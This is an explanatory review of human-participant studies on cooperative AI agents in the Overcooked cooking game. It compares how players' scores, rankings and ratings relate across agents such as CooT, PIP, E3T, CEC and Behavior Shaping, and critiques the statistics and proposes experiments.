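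The preference for CooT is clearer. If the four agents were equally good, each would be ranked first about nine times, and a given agent would get 18 first-place rankings in only about one study in a thousand. CooT's advantage over MEP alone is less certain, because coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 about 8% of the time.

Which partner players liked least depends on the measure. HSP beat the imitation agent on both ratings, but each was the first choice of five players, and HSP drew slightly more negative comments. Wang and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the 144 comments and then checked the results by hand. By this count, MEP drew slightly fewer negative comments than CooT. The mismatch between the imitation agent's score and its ratings therefore seems real, but saying that players simply liked HSP better would overstate the evidence.

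It is also somewhat unclear what the ranking measured. Players read in the instructions that they would rank the agents "according to their performance", but the question on the ranking screen was about "cooperation ability". They could also see the current score throughout. Some may have put CooT first because it had earned the most points, which would make the agreement between score and preference partly automatic. One player wrote about CooT, "We play our own rules and get the highest grade." Another was disappointed that CooT, though good at the game, "refused to adapt to my strategy".

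### A clear favourite and a near tie

The 66 players in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* agreed more strongly. They played Burrito, a cooking game with more steps than Overcooked, in a version where players and agents see only the squares near them. The new agent, PIP, estimates where its partner is when out of sight, and what the partner will probably do next. The two comparison agents, GAMMA and GOAT, train with partners that a model generates, but GOAT's training searches for partners that are difficult for the agent. Each person played one two-minute round with each agent.

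| Agent | Average score | Ranked first by | Overall rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | 476.0 | 48 players (72.7%) | 5.27 |
| GOAT | 370.4 | 8 players (12.1%) | 3.18 |
| GAMMA | 355.7 | 10 players (15.2%) | 3.45 |

Players scored about 29% more with PIP than with GOAT and 34% more than with GAMMA, and almost three quarters of them ranked PIP first. They scored slightly more with GOAT than with GAMMA, but fewer players ranked GOAT first and they rated it lower. The differences between GOAT and GAMMA are too small to show that players preferred the lower-scoring partner.

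GOAT's average score was 14.7 points higher. The two averages have standard errors of 18.4 and 19.7, so if the two sets of scores are unrelated, the difference has a standard error of about 27, and the lead is only about half of that. The same people played with both agents, which can make the comparison more precise because good players tend to score well with either. But the lead would be statistically significant only if the correlation between a player's two scores were about 0.93 or higher, which is hard to believe when each score comes from a single two-minute round.

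The first-place rankings are even weaker evidence of a preference. Eighteen people ranked one of these two agents first, and they split 10 to 8. If each had chosen between the two by coin flip, the split would have been at least that uneven about 81% of the time.

The most reasonable conclusion is that GAMMA and GOAT scored about the same and players liked them about equally. Players rated GAMMA higher in all six survey categories, by 0.18 to 0.42 points. If the categories were independent and the agents equally good, one of the two would lead in all six only about 3% of the time. But a halo effect could have raised all six ratings together, and the published tests compare PIP with each rival, not GAMMA with GOAT.

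### Do large gaps in score settle the matter?

These results suggest that people prefer an agent that scores far more than another, but that when the scores are close, their preference depends on other qualities. The CooT and Burrito studies report enough numbers to test this on nine pairs of agents.

| Higher scorer and lower scorer | Lead in score | Rating of higher scorer | Rating of lower scorer |
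|---|---|---|---|
| MEP and imitation agent | 4% | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| GOAT and GAMMA | 4% | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| CooT and MEP | 20% | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| CooT and imitation agent | 25% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Imitation agent and HSP | 26% | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| PIP and GOAT | 29% | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| MEP and HSP | 31% | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| PIP and GAMMA | 34% | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| CooT and HSP | 57% | 4.0 | 2.7 |

*Collaboration ratings for the CooT study and overall ratings for the Burrito study.*

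The rule holds fairly well. In six of the seven pairs where one agent leads by at least 20%, the higher scorer also has the higher rating. The exception is the imitation agent, which outscored HSP by 26% but did not get a higher rating. This is a rough test because there are so few agents, and the imitation agent alone appears in three of the nine rows.

There is better support for the second half of the rule, that other qualities can matter a good deal when scores are close. In Strouse's study, BCP and PP delivered almost the same number of soups, but players still clearly preferred one of them. MEP and the imitation agent are a similar case.

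However, the size of an agent's lead in score is a poor guide to how much more people will like it. People scored 57% more with CooT than with HSP and rated it 1.3 points higher. They scored only 4% more with MEP than with the imitation agent, but rated it 1.4 points higher. If ratings mainly reflected the score, the rating gap should have been much larger for CooT than for MEP.

The researchers who ran each of the four studies had also developed the winning agent (FCP, HiPT, CooT or PIP). A paper about a new agent is more persuasive if the agent wins on both score and preference, so researchers have less reason to publish when it wins on only one. The match between score and preference in all four studies may therefore exaggerate how often players prefer the partner they score most with.

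### Good behaviour could cause both

Even if players always preferred the partner they scored most with, that wouldn't show that they care about the score. An agent that steps out of the way saves the player time, which leads to more soups, and also spares them the irritation of being stuck. Scores and preferences would then rise together even if players ignored the score.

FCP's behaviour fits this explanation. Strouse and colleagues found that it moved 35% of the time, more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. They take this as a sign that it got stuck less often. In kitchens with two pots, FCP used its favourite pot about 55% of the time and people used theirs about 57%, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. An agent that keeps to one pot leaves soup unmade when the player has started filling the other, and it is probably also annoying to work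 with.

Players' comments in the CooT study were also mostly about behaviour. They complained that agents blocked them, picked up dishes before there was any soup, or ignored onions on the counter. Very few mentioned points. But people may not know exactly why they like a partner, and a good score could make them more forgiving of a few collisions.

How much a player likes an agent could also affect the score. A player who decides an agent is hopeless may stop leaving onions for it and cook alone, which lowers the score in kitchens where passing onions is faster.

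Researchers could separate these explanations by changing the score without changing the agent. They could have people play with the same agent in the same kitchen, once with a cooking time of 10 steps and once with 30, instead of the usual 20, and tell them that these were two different partners. Pairs would deliver more soup with the shorter cooking time, even though the agent was the same. If players also rated the partner in that round higher, they would be crediting it for the score. The agent might get in the way more or less often when the soup cooks faster, so researchers would also have to count collisions.

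Whether players prefer the partner they score most with matters for how developers train agents. If people mainly want points, a higher score will make an agent more popular no matter how it achieves that score. But people may mainly want a partner that stays out of the way and uses what they put on the counter. In that case, an agent could gain points by making the player adapt more, without becoming more popular.

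## A case in which players rated lower-scoring partners higher

In a 2025 study by Jha and colleagues, 80 players scored highest with an agent called E3T but gave better ratings to another, CEC, which had never trained in the kitchen where they played. In the four other studies that recorded both scores and preferences, the top-scoring agent was also the favourite.

### Two ways to prepare for a stranger

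E3T trains in the same kitchen where it will later play, alongside a partly random copy of itself. In the version that Jha and colleagues trained, the copy moved at random on about half its turns. One random move in six is still the right one, so a copy that has learned the right move makes it about 58% of the time. E3T predicts its partner's next move from the partner's last five moves.

CEC trains with an ordinary copy of itself in generated kitchens. The generator takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places the onions, dishes, pots and serving counters at random, and sometimes rotates the whole kitchen 90 degrees. It discards any kitchen that matches one of the five originals. So before the study, CEC had probably trained in many kitchens with the same loop shape as Coordination Ring, but never one with the pots and onions in their usual places.

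Jha and colleagues also made a fine-tuned version, CEC-FT, by giving CEC an extra 100 million time steps of self-play in the test kitchen, about 3% of the 3 billion that every agent had already trained for.

Before testing the agents with people, the researchers paired each one with separately trained agents of the same kind. In these pairings, CEC scored higher than E3T on average across the five standard kitchens. When the agents played with people, E3T scored higher than CEC.

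### What the players did and said

Jha and colleagues recruited the players online and assigned 40 to Counter Circuit and 40 to Coordination Ring, which they considered the two hardest of the standard kitchens. Players worked with E3T, the two versions of CEC, a plain self-play agent, and FCP, which trains with frozen self-play partners. They also worked with versions of the self-play agent and FCP that had trained for a different kitchen. The agents came in random order, and each round used a copy from a different training run. A round lasted 200 time steps, long enough to make a few soups.

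After each round, players rated the agent on seven points:

- whether it adapted to them
- whether its actions were consistent
- whether it behaved like a human
- whether it often got in their way
- whether it was frustrating
- whether they enjoyed playing with it
- how well it could coordinate with them

CEC and CEC-FT both scored higher than self-play and FCP but lower than E3T. Players nevertheless rated CEC the most adaptive, consistent and enjoyable, the best at coordinating and the least frustrating. They also rated CEC-FT higher than E3T overall (t = 3.12, p < .01).

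Players rated lower-scoring agents above higher-scoring ones only among the top scorers. The self-play and FCP agents that had trained for another kitchen did badly, and players found them the most frustrating.

E3T isn't an especially unpleasant partner either. In *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2023), 20 people each played 30 one-minute rounds, half with E3T and half with MEP, the population agent whose practice partners vary their behaviour. E3T scored higher on average. Players rated it more intelligent and more cooperative in all five kitchens, and more of them preferred it overall. But Yan and colleagues used the copies of each agent that had scored best with an imitation of human play, while Jha and colleagues drew copies from all their training runs, so players in the later study may have met some worse copies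 of E3T.

### How an agent can please people and lose soups

Jha and colleagues attribute the result mainly to how the agents move. They counted collisions between the player and the agent, and CEC had the fewest on average. When they played with the agents themselves, they also noticed that CEC was much better at getting out of the way, even when this might lower the score.

Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC learned to avoid collisions because the habit is useful in almost any kitchen. An agent that always practises in the same kitchen can memorise a route instead. One of their self-play agents learned to circle Counter Circuit clockwise and another counterclockwise, and the two struggled to work together. Each seemed to use at most one of the two pots. A CEC agent moved around more of the kitchen, spent most time near the pots, ingredients and serving counter, and could work with either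 self-play agent. They point out that covering more of the kitchen doesn't prove much by itself, because an agent moving at random would do so too.

Collisions waste time, but avoiding them can still lower the score if the wrong partner gives way. Suppose Maya and an agent are playing a 200-step round in Coordination Ring. Maya brings the onions and the agent takes out the finished soup. Once per soup they meet head-on, when the agent is carrying a dish to the pot and Maya is going back for an onion. If Maya backs up, the agent gets to the pot straight away and the pair make a soup every 40 steps. If the agent backs up, Maya gets her onion sooner, but the finished soup sits in the pot for another 10 steps. She can't add the onion until the pot is empty, so each soup takes 50 steps.

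| | Agent that holds its ground | Agent that gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per soup | 40 | 50 |
| Soups in the round | 5 | 4 |
| Points | 100 | 80 |
| Times Maya has to back up | 5 | 0 |

*An invented example.*

Maya notices every time she has to back up, but not the missing fifth soup, because she never sees the round in which she would have delivered it. Suppose, as in the earlier invented ratings, that each soup adds 0.6 points to a rating and a partner who is often in the way loses 1 point. Maya would then rate the agent that holds its ground 4.6 and the one that gives way 5.0.

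An agent loses points by giving way when its own task is more urgent than its partner's. But if Maya had been carrying the dish and the agent had been going for an onion, the agent would have helped the pair's score by backing up.

Jha and colleagues also think that CEC goes along with players' bad plans. In Counter Circuit, for example, a player might carry every onion around the long counter instead of passing it across. An agent that goes along with this will make fewer soups than one that starts passing onions, provided the player notices them. Players rated E3T less adaptive than CEC, and Jha and colleagues suspect that E3T focuses too much on the score.

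Kang and colleagues' results in the same two kitchens are consistent with this. They paired each agent first with a copy from the same training run and then with agents trained by the same method in other runs. Their own agent, SBC, trains with practice partners that lose points for getting into certain situations.

| Kitchen | Agent | With its own copy | With copies from other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
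| Counter Circuit | E3T | 121 | 38 |
| Counter Circuit | CEC | 82 | 52 |
| Counter Circuit | SBC | 246 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | E3T | 181 | 98 |
| Coordination Ring | CEC | 203 | 175 |
| Coordination Ring | SBC | 333 | 316 |

*Average points per round, from Kang and colleagues.*

E3T lost 69% of its points in Counter Circuit when its partner came from another training run, and CEC lost 37%. In Coordination Ring, E3T lost 46% and CEC lost 14%. E3T seems to learn conventions that it can't easily drop when a partner doesn't share them.

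E3T most likely scored so well with people because they adapted to it. A person can work out which way E3T goes around the kitchen and follow it, while another E3T agent with the opposite habit apparently can't. The imitation agent in the CooT study showed a similar pattern. However, Kang and colleagues trained E3T for only 30 million steps and made its practice partner less random, so their E3T may have been more rigid than the one Jha's players played with.

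### How strong is the evidence?

Players rated CEC-FT, which had trained in the test kitchen, significantly better than E3T. Ordinary CEC also had better average ratings than E3T, but Jha and colleagues report no significance test for that comparison. It is therefore less certain that people preferred CEC, the agent new to the kitchen, to E3T.

The paper doesn't report a statistical test of E3T's lead in score either, and it describes CEC's score as approaching E3T's. If the real gap is very small, players lost few or no points with the partner they liked better, and the result is weaker evidence that people will accept a lower score for a more pleasant partner.

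Jha and colleagues don't say exactly how they ran their test, and the size of the difference in ratings depends on it. If they compared one average rating per player for each agent, a t of 3.12 implies that about 64% of players would rate CEC-FT above E3T, while over a third would do the opposite. If they treated each player's seven answers as separate data points, t is too large, because answers from the same person tend to agree. The corrected value would be about 1.6, which is not significant.

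Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how much the answers agree, was 0.874. For seven items that vary about equally, this means an average correlation of about 0.50 between pairs, after reversing the scores for the two complaints (being in the way and being frustrating). If every pair had this correlation, a single general opinion of the agent could account for 57% of the variation in the answers. Jha and colleagues also calculated the correlation for each of the 21 pairs and grouped the ratings that rose and fell together, to see what players think makes a good partner.

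So the seven ratings are far from seven independent pieces of evidence for CEC. But a halo effect can't easily explain why players rated CEC higher. If they had based their general opinion on the score, E3T should have had the better ratings. Something other than the score must have made the difference, though the questionnaire is too coarse to show what it was.

Jha and colleagues describe CEC and CEC-FT as "preferred partners", but they didn't ask players to choose between agents. Wang and colleagues had people rank their agents at the end, which gives more direct evidence of a preference. Players might have found E3T annoying and still wanted it on their team, especially if they were earning money for each soup. Strouse's players earned most of their pay that way. Jha and colleagues report paying people at the minimum wage and mention no bonus, so their players may have cared less about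 points, which could explain part of the difference between the two studies.

All the participants spoke fluent English, and Jha and colleagues warn that the participants' culture may have affected both how they played and what they thought of the agents. For example, stepping aside for a partner might seem polite in one culture and indecisive in another.

### Did players mind the collisions?

An agent that stood in a corner all round would hardly ever collide with anyone, so a lower collision rate is not a reliable sign of better adaptability, although Jha and colleagues treat it as one on their project page. They counted collisions per round, which favours agents that move less, while Kang's count per delivered soup favours agents that score more. Collisions per 100 steps in which both players try to move would be a fairer measure than either.

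CEC also differs from E3T in many ways besides its collisions, and any of these could have affected the ratings. For example, it may use the pots differently, react faster when a player changes direction, or hesitate more. CEC's lower score may also have little to do with giving way. Its performance was still improving when training stopped at 3 billion steps, so it may just have been less skilled at the game.

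An experiment could test whether collisions explain CEC's better ratings by removing the collisions without changing the agents. The same people would play with both CEC and E3T, once under the normal rules and once under a rule that lets players walk through each other. If collisions are the explanation, CEC's advantage should disappear when players can't block each other. If the advantage stays the same, players must like something else about CEC. On rough assumptions, and if the original difference is typical, about 130 players would give an 80% chance of detecting that the advantage had disappeared.

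This would not separate the effect of fewer collisions from the effect of the partner giving way. To do so, researchers could make two versions of E3T that behave identically until they meet the player head-on. One version would then back up, and the other would stay put until the player moved. The version that backs up might score less, so researchers should compare rounds with the same number of soups as well as the overall averages. At the end, players could choose which version to keep for another ten rounds, at a fixed rate of pay. If most chose the version that backs up and scored less with it, that would be much stronger evidence than any of the ratings so far.

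### A successor that did well on both

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues built an agent called CECP, which combines CEC's changing kitchens with FCP's varied partners. It trained in generated kitchens with frozen copies of several CEC agents, taken from different stages of their training. CECP also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which is hard to do without guessing the partner's next move.

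Jha and colleagues had already tried to combine changing kitchens with varied partners by training CEC with the half-random practice partner from E3T. This version averaged 28 points with separately trained copies in the five standard kitchens, compared with 131 for ordinary CEC. They thought it probably needed a larger network and more training.

Zhang and colleagues tested CECP with 73 people, each of whom played in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. After a tutorial, participants played one 200-step round with each of six agents in random order and answered the same seven questions on a five-point scale. The other five agents were FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, CEC and PACE, which gets extra reward in training for working out what kind of partner it has.

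CECP scored significantly higher than all the others. Players also rated it the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least obstructive. CEC, which players had liked in 2025 despite its lower score, now trailed CECP on both score and these ratings.

One of Zhang's tests with program partners suggests how an agent can adapt without losing soups. In Coordination Ring, CECP is holding an onion, and the nearer pot contains one onion while the farther pot contains two. With a fully trained partner, CECP usually uses the nearer pot, apparently because it can rely on the partner to help fill the pots. With a partner from early in training, it tends to walk to the farther pot and complete that soup itself. Adapting to a weak partner helps the score here, whereas CEC's habit of following people may have lowered its score.

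However, E3T was not among the six agents, so the study doesn't repeat the comparison in which scores and ratings disagreed. CECP's lead over CEC shows only that both CEC's scores and its ratings could be improved. E3T might have scored higher than CECP and still been rated lower.

Kang's study fills part of this gap because its participants played with both E3T and CEC. They also played with SBC, which scored higher, collided less and got better ratings than either. SBC uses E3T's two main ideas, random moves and predicting what the partner will do next, so an agent can use them and still be liked. Even if tuning inflated SBC's advantage somewhat, an agent can score as well as E3T and be as pleasant to play with as CEC.

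The conflict in Jha's study therefore seems to come mostly from those particular agents. E3T could have treated its partner better, and CEC could have cooked better. A better agent could give way only when the player's task is more urgent than its own.

Some conflict would probably remain even then, because people don't always play well. If Maya insists on carrying every onion around the long counter, even an excellent agent has to either go along with her and deliver fewer soups or keep putting onions on the counter until she picks one up. Maya might find the second approach annoying, at least until she understands why the agent is doing it.

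## Predictability and control over what the partner does

In surveys, people often say that AI teammates should be predictable, but McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) point out in *Controllable Complementarity* that few experiments have tested this. In their own experiment, knowing how a partner was supposed to behave hardly increased players' enjoyment of it, but deciding how it should behave clearly did.

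### What "predictable" can mean

A player who calls a partner predictable may mean any of these:

- The partner is consistent, so it does the same thing whenever the same situation comes up.
- The player can foresee what the partner will do next.
- The player understands why the partner does it.
- The player has set the partner's behaviour and expects it to comply.

An agent can be consistent and still surprise people. Zhang and colleagues trained their CEC agents in constantly changing kitchens. They found that when these agents stand just below the right-hand pot in Counter Circuit with an onion, some tend to put it in the pot and others tend to walk off to the left. A player paired with one that walks off will probably expect it to fill the pot at first. After a few rounds, the player can predict that it will walk off but may still not know why.

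People can't always predict an agent they understand, either. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, built agents that follow a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the kitchen. Each branch ends in a set of probabilities for different actions instead of a single action. Someone who had memorized the whole tree might still know only that the agent had a 70% chance of fetching an onion.

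An agent can also be predictable and still be a bad partner. When Paleja and colleagues tried passing ingredients over the counter to one of the 2019 agents in Coordination Ring, the agent stood still for about 80% of the rest of the round. A player could easily predict this the second time but would not like it any better.

### An agent that always goes the same way round

*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* suggests that a fixed route made one of its agents more popular. The study tested COLE, which trains with a population of simulated partners. It recruited 148 students and kept 130 after removing questionnaires that were incomplete or all zeros.

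Each student played one round with COLE and one with a rival in each of the five standard kitchens. The rival was a self-play agent, FCP, MEP or PBT (an agent from a group that had learned together). Each student had the same rival throughout, so only about 32 people made each comparison. The students could tell the two agents apart by the colour of the chef's hat. At the end, they said which agent cooperated more fluently, which they preferred playing with and which they understood better.

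| COLE compared with | More fluent | Preferred | Better understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| PBT | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| FCP | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| MEP | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

*Average answers. Values near 1 favour COLE strongly, and 0.5 means no preference.*

The values above 0.8 are average strengths of preference, not probabilities, although the researchers take them to mean that players thought COLE had an over 80% chance of beating self-play. If the researchers spread the seven possible answers evenly between 0 and 1, a group in which everyone slightly preferred COLE would average 0.67, about the same as the preference over MEP.

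Players preferred COLE to every rival and said they understood it better. Against each rival, the preference was slightly stronger (by 0.07 or 0.08) than the advantage in understanding, so understanding is probably not the only reason they liked COLE. A halo effect could also have made the three answers more alike.

After every round, students also rated each agent on its teamwork, its contribution and how well they understood its intentions. In Coordination Ring, they rated MEP slightly higher than COLE. The researchers watched recordings of these rounds and saw that MEP always moved counterclockwise, so students quickly learned to fit their own routes to it. COLE varied its route with the situation, which could lead to more conflicts. The researchers call MEP's high ratings a misconception, because students credited it with good teamwork when it was merely easy to adapt to.

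That seems unfair to the players. Someone who correctly expects MEP to go counterclockwise understands something about it. Players also scored slightly more with MEP than with COLE in this kitchen, so they had some reason to rate MEP's contribution higher.

The higher score also makes the researchers' explanation hard to check, since players may have liked MEP because they delivered more soup with it. A fixed route can't be enough by itself to make players prefer an agent, because self-play agents also settle on one direction, yet players rated the self-play agent below COLE in the same kitchen.

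Skill may explain part of the link between predictability and good ratings. The CECP agent, which learned in training to predict the next state of the kitchen, predicted people's movements more accurately in rounds with higher scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled partners are easier to predict, perhaps because a good player usually takes the sensible next step. If people find skilled agents easier to predict for the same reason, a good rating for predictability may partly reflect skill.

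### One agent with adjustable habits

McDonald and Gonzalez wanted a partner whose habits players could set themselves, so they developed a training method called Behavior Shaping. It works like self-play, except that the agent also receives three numbers, called weights, along with the state of the kitchen. There is one weight for delivering soup, one for putting onions in a pot and one for plating, which means scooping the finished soup into a dish. At each step, the agent's reward is

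reward = team reward + *w*₁ × delivered + *w*₂ × added an onion + *w*₃ × plated

The team reward is 1 for each delivered soup, no matter who delivers it. The other terms count only what the agent itself does. "Delivered", for example, is 1 if the agent has just delivered a soup and 0 otherwise.

Before each practice round, the software draws new weights at random from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Filling pots increases an agent's reward if its weight for onions is high, and reduces it if the weight is negative. Since the agent always receives its current weights, it can learn a different way of playing for each combination. After training, a person can choose the agent's behaviour by setting the weights.

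In the experiments, a weight of 1 stood for "Encourage", 0 for "Neutral" and −1 for "Discourage". When players had access to the controls, a single "Delivering Dishes" setting covered both delivering and plating. The formula gives the agent's reward for one soup, which takes three onions:

| Onions | Delivering | Agent does everything | Agent adds onions, player does the rest | Player adds onions, agent does the rest |
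|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Encourage | Encourage | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Encourage | Discourage | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| Discourage | Encourage | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| Discourage | Discourage | −4 | −2 | −1 |

*Calculated from the formula, ignoring any discount for later rewards.*

The third row shows a partner that specialises in onions. It earns 4 points if the player delivers the soup and only 2 if it does everything itself. Since 2 points is better than none, the agent gains by delivering the soup despite its settings if the player never does. With both jobs on "Discourage", the agent loses points in all three cases and gains 1 only if the player makes and delivers the whole soup alone, so its best plan is to do nothing. McDonald and Gonzalez left this combination out when they assigned settings to players.

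Because the agent practises with a copy of itself that has its own random weights, it also meets partners with many different habits without the researchers having to train a whole population. HSP gives simulated partners private goals too, but people then play with a separate agent that trained alongside those partners, whereas here they play with the agent that has the private goals.

### Playing without the controls

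McDonald and Gonzalez first checked that the agent was a decent partner. They set every weight to 0, hid the controls and had 59 people from the online work site Amazon Mechanical Turk compare it with an ordinary self-play agent. Each person made ten comparisons, two in each kitchen. For each comparison, they played for 45 seconds with each agent and then said which they preferred.

People delivered significantly more soup with the Behavior Shaping agent, and preferred it, in four of the five kitchens. The exception was Forced Coordination, where only the player beside the pots can do any of the three weighted jobs. The agent always had that position, so its practice partners on the other side had no reason to vary their habits.

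People preferred the higher-scoring partner in this experiment, as they did in the studies of FCP, HiPT, CooT and PIP. But a plain self-play agent is a weak baseline, and the comparison couldn't show what people prefer when two partners score the same.

### Hidden, fixed and adjustable settings

The second experiment had 116 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, who earned a bonus for each dish they delivered. Each person played ten rounds in each of two kitchens. The first nine consisted of three rounds with each of these partners:

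- The adjustable partner let players choose both settings before a round and showed their choice on the screen.
- The fixed partner had random settings, which players could see but not change.
- The hidden partner also had random settings, but players couldn't see them.

All three partners were the same trained program. The fixed and hidden partners kept their settings from round to round, so they were equally consistent. The only difference between them was that players had to work out the hidden partner's habits by watching it.

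After each round, players rated how much they agreed that the partner was enjoyable, predictable and effective. McDonald and Gonzalez divided the scale into 21 steps and analysed the answers from 2,083 rounds with a regression, which estimates how much each factor adds to a rating when the others stay the same. The regression accounted for the kitchen, the partner's settings, the number of dishes and some players' tendency to rate higher than others.

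| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | +1.76 | +0.39 | +0.18 |
| Adjustable settings | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| Each extra dish | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

*Change in rating, in steps. The first two rows are compared with hidden settings. From McDonald and Gonzalez.*

For two rounds in the same kitchen, with the same settings and five dishes each, the model estimates that players rate predictability 1.76 steps higher when they can see the settings than when they can't. The increases of 0.18 steps in enjoyment and 0.39 in effectiveness are not statistically significant. If players have also chosen the settings, they rate enjoyment 1.39 steps higher than with hidden settings.

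None of these effects is huge. On a seven-point scale, 1.76 steps would be about half a point and 1.39 steps about 0.4.

The display made the partner more predictable but not much more enjoyable. The margin of error allows for a small gain in enjoyment, up to about 0.6 steps, which is less than half of what players gained from adjustable settings.

The display showed players which job the partner would do, such as filling pots, but not which route it would take around the kitchen. In Coordination Ring, the route may be more useful to know, so the result doesn't rule out the COLE researchers' explanation for MEP's popularity.

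### Is control worth a dish of soup?

Adjustable settings added 1.39 steps to enjoyment, and each extra dish was associated with 1.23 more steps, so the effect of adjustable settings was equivalent to about 1.1 extra dishes. The model predicts about the same enjoyment for a round with five dishes and an adjustable partner as for one with six dishes and a hidden partner. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5 dishes.

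Players rated the rounds they had played, and the model was used afterwards to compare those ratings. They were never asked to choose between an extra dish and more control, so this doesn't show that they would give up a dish to have control.

The value of a dish is also uncertain, because the researchers chose which partner people played with but not how many dishes the pair delivered. Rounds with more dishes were probably also rounds in which the partner kept out of the way, which people enjoy in itself. If so, an extra dish alone adds less than 1.23 steps, and control is worth more than 1.1 dishes.

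The model also compares rounds with the same score, so it counts any enjoyment that came from delivering more soup towards the score and not towards control. The full effect of control could therefore be larger than 1.39 steps if choosing the settings helped players deliver more soup, or smaller if it led them to deliver less.

A second analysis covers only the fixed and adjustable partners and accounts for how well players thought the partner had followed its settings. In this analysis, control adds 0.83 steps to enjoyment and each dish adds 0.63, so control is worth about 1.3 dishes, slightly different from the first estimate.

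Researchers could directly measure how much players would give up for control by charging for it. Before the last round, they could offer each player an adjustable partner for a price, such as the bonus on one dish, and vary that price between players. The price at which half the players refuse would be roughly what control is worth to a typical player.

Players chose their partner for the tenth round, and most chose the adjustable one. This is a revealed preference, but players didn't have to pay for the adjustable partner, and anyone who had liked the fixed partner could give the adjustable one the same settings. Players also earned a bonus for each dish, so even someone who cared only about money had a good reason to choose the adjustable partner.

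### When a partner ignores its settings

Players also rated how well the fixed and adjustable partners had followed their settings. A rating one step higher on this scale went with enjoyment 0.57 steps higher for a fixed partner and 0.73 steps higher for an adjustable one. For ratings of effectiveness, the figures were 0.55 and 0.73. How well a partner followed its settings therefore mattered more to its ratings when the player had chosen those settings.

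In the model, when a partner is rated five steps below average for following its settings, enjoyment drops by about 2.9 steps if the partner is fixed and about 3.7 if it is adjustable. The extra drop of about 0.8 steps nearly cancels the 0.83 steps that an adjustable partner gains from being adjustable. Adding controls that the agent often ignores may therefore be no better than having no controls.

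However, the players judged how well the agent obeyed its settings, so a halo effect could explain part of this pattern. Counting how often the agent did a job its settings discouraged would be a better test, although the player's behaviour affects that count too. For example, an agent may deliver soup against its settings only because the player has left the soup in the pot.

### The settings players chose

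McDonald and Gonzalez expected people who value predictability to choose a specialist, with one job set to "Encourage" and the other to "Discourage". A partner with one job has fewer things it might do next.

In Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, players favoured specialists in the last round, although other settings scored as well or better on average. In Forced Coordination, nearly everyone encouraged both jobs, which makes sense because the agent has to do both. In Counter Circuit, players were split between an onion specialist and a partner encouraged to do both jobs, though neither was the best choice for the score.

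McDonald and Gonzalez see some indication here that people value predictability over points. That is possible, but the ratings don't support it very well. Players found the fixed partner more predictable than the hidden one but enjoyed it hardly any more.

The players may also not have known which settings scored best. Two settings with three options each make nine combinations, and a player could try at most three of them in a kitchen before the last round. Without seeing the averages, they could reasonably guess that a pair works faster if each player has one job. Showing players the average score for each combination before they choose would test this. Players who still chose lower-scoring specialists would be knowingly giving up points.

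### Reading an agent's rules and rewriting them

Paleja and colleagues let some players rewrite their partner's decision tree and others only look at it. They divided 50 people into five groups of ten. Everyone played four rounds in Forced Coordination and four in a larger kitchen where soups with both onions and tomatoes earned more than soups with one ingredient. Four of the groups started with the same tree:

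- One group could change the tree after each round in a visual editor.
- In another, the agent retrained itself between rounds, and players saw the new tree.
- A third group saw the tree, which never changed.
- A fourth group had the same unchanging agent but never saw its tree.

In the larger kitchen, players who could edit the tree rated the teamwork as more fluent than did players who never saw it (p < .01) or players whose agent had retrained itself (p < .01). Seeing the tree without being able to edit it did not significantly improve the score or the ratings.

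This resembles the result of the settings experiment, where choosing the settings also did more for players than seeing them. But players who edited the tree scored more than those who only saw it, so their ratings may reflect the higher score rather than the control they had. The trees were also very small, with two or three possible endings, so players could probably learn most of what a tree contained by watching the agent for a round.

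The fifth group played with FCP, whose rules nobody could read or change. In Forced Coordination, this group scored significantly higher than the group that edited its partner (p < .001), yet the ratings of the five groups didn't differ significantly. Perhaps control over the partner made up for the lower score. With ten people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a fairly large difference in ratings.

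Editing a tree is also much harder than choosing between "Encourage" and "Discourage". Players gave the editor an average usability score of 58, but some scored it above 75 and others below 35. In the larger kitchen, players familiar with decision trees improved more from round to round. Control probably appeals most to people who find it easy to use.

### Do players simply like choosing?

Players may enjoy making a choice whatever the partner does afterwards. If so, developers could please them with settings that do nothing.

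Studies of social media provide some evidence for this. Vaccaro and colleagues, in *The illusion of control* (2018), found that people were more satisfied with a news feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), repeated the test with 762 people. A fake slider for adjusting the popularity of posts raised satisfaction only slightly, and only among people who used it. If people had valued just having the option, those who never touched the slider should have been more satisfied too.

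*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it actually improved their chances. People might still enjoy a choice that they know makes no difference.

Fake settings would probably work less well in a cooking game than in a social media feed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people often blamed themselves when a feed didn't match their settings, even if the settings worked at random. It's hard to tell whether a feed contains more popular posts, but much easier to see that a partner with onions set to "Discourage" is carrying one. Players in the settings experiment also gave lower ratings to partners they thought had disobeyed.

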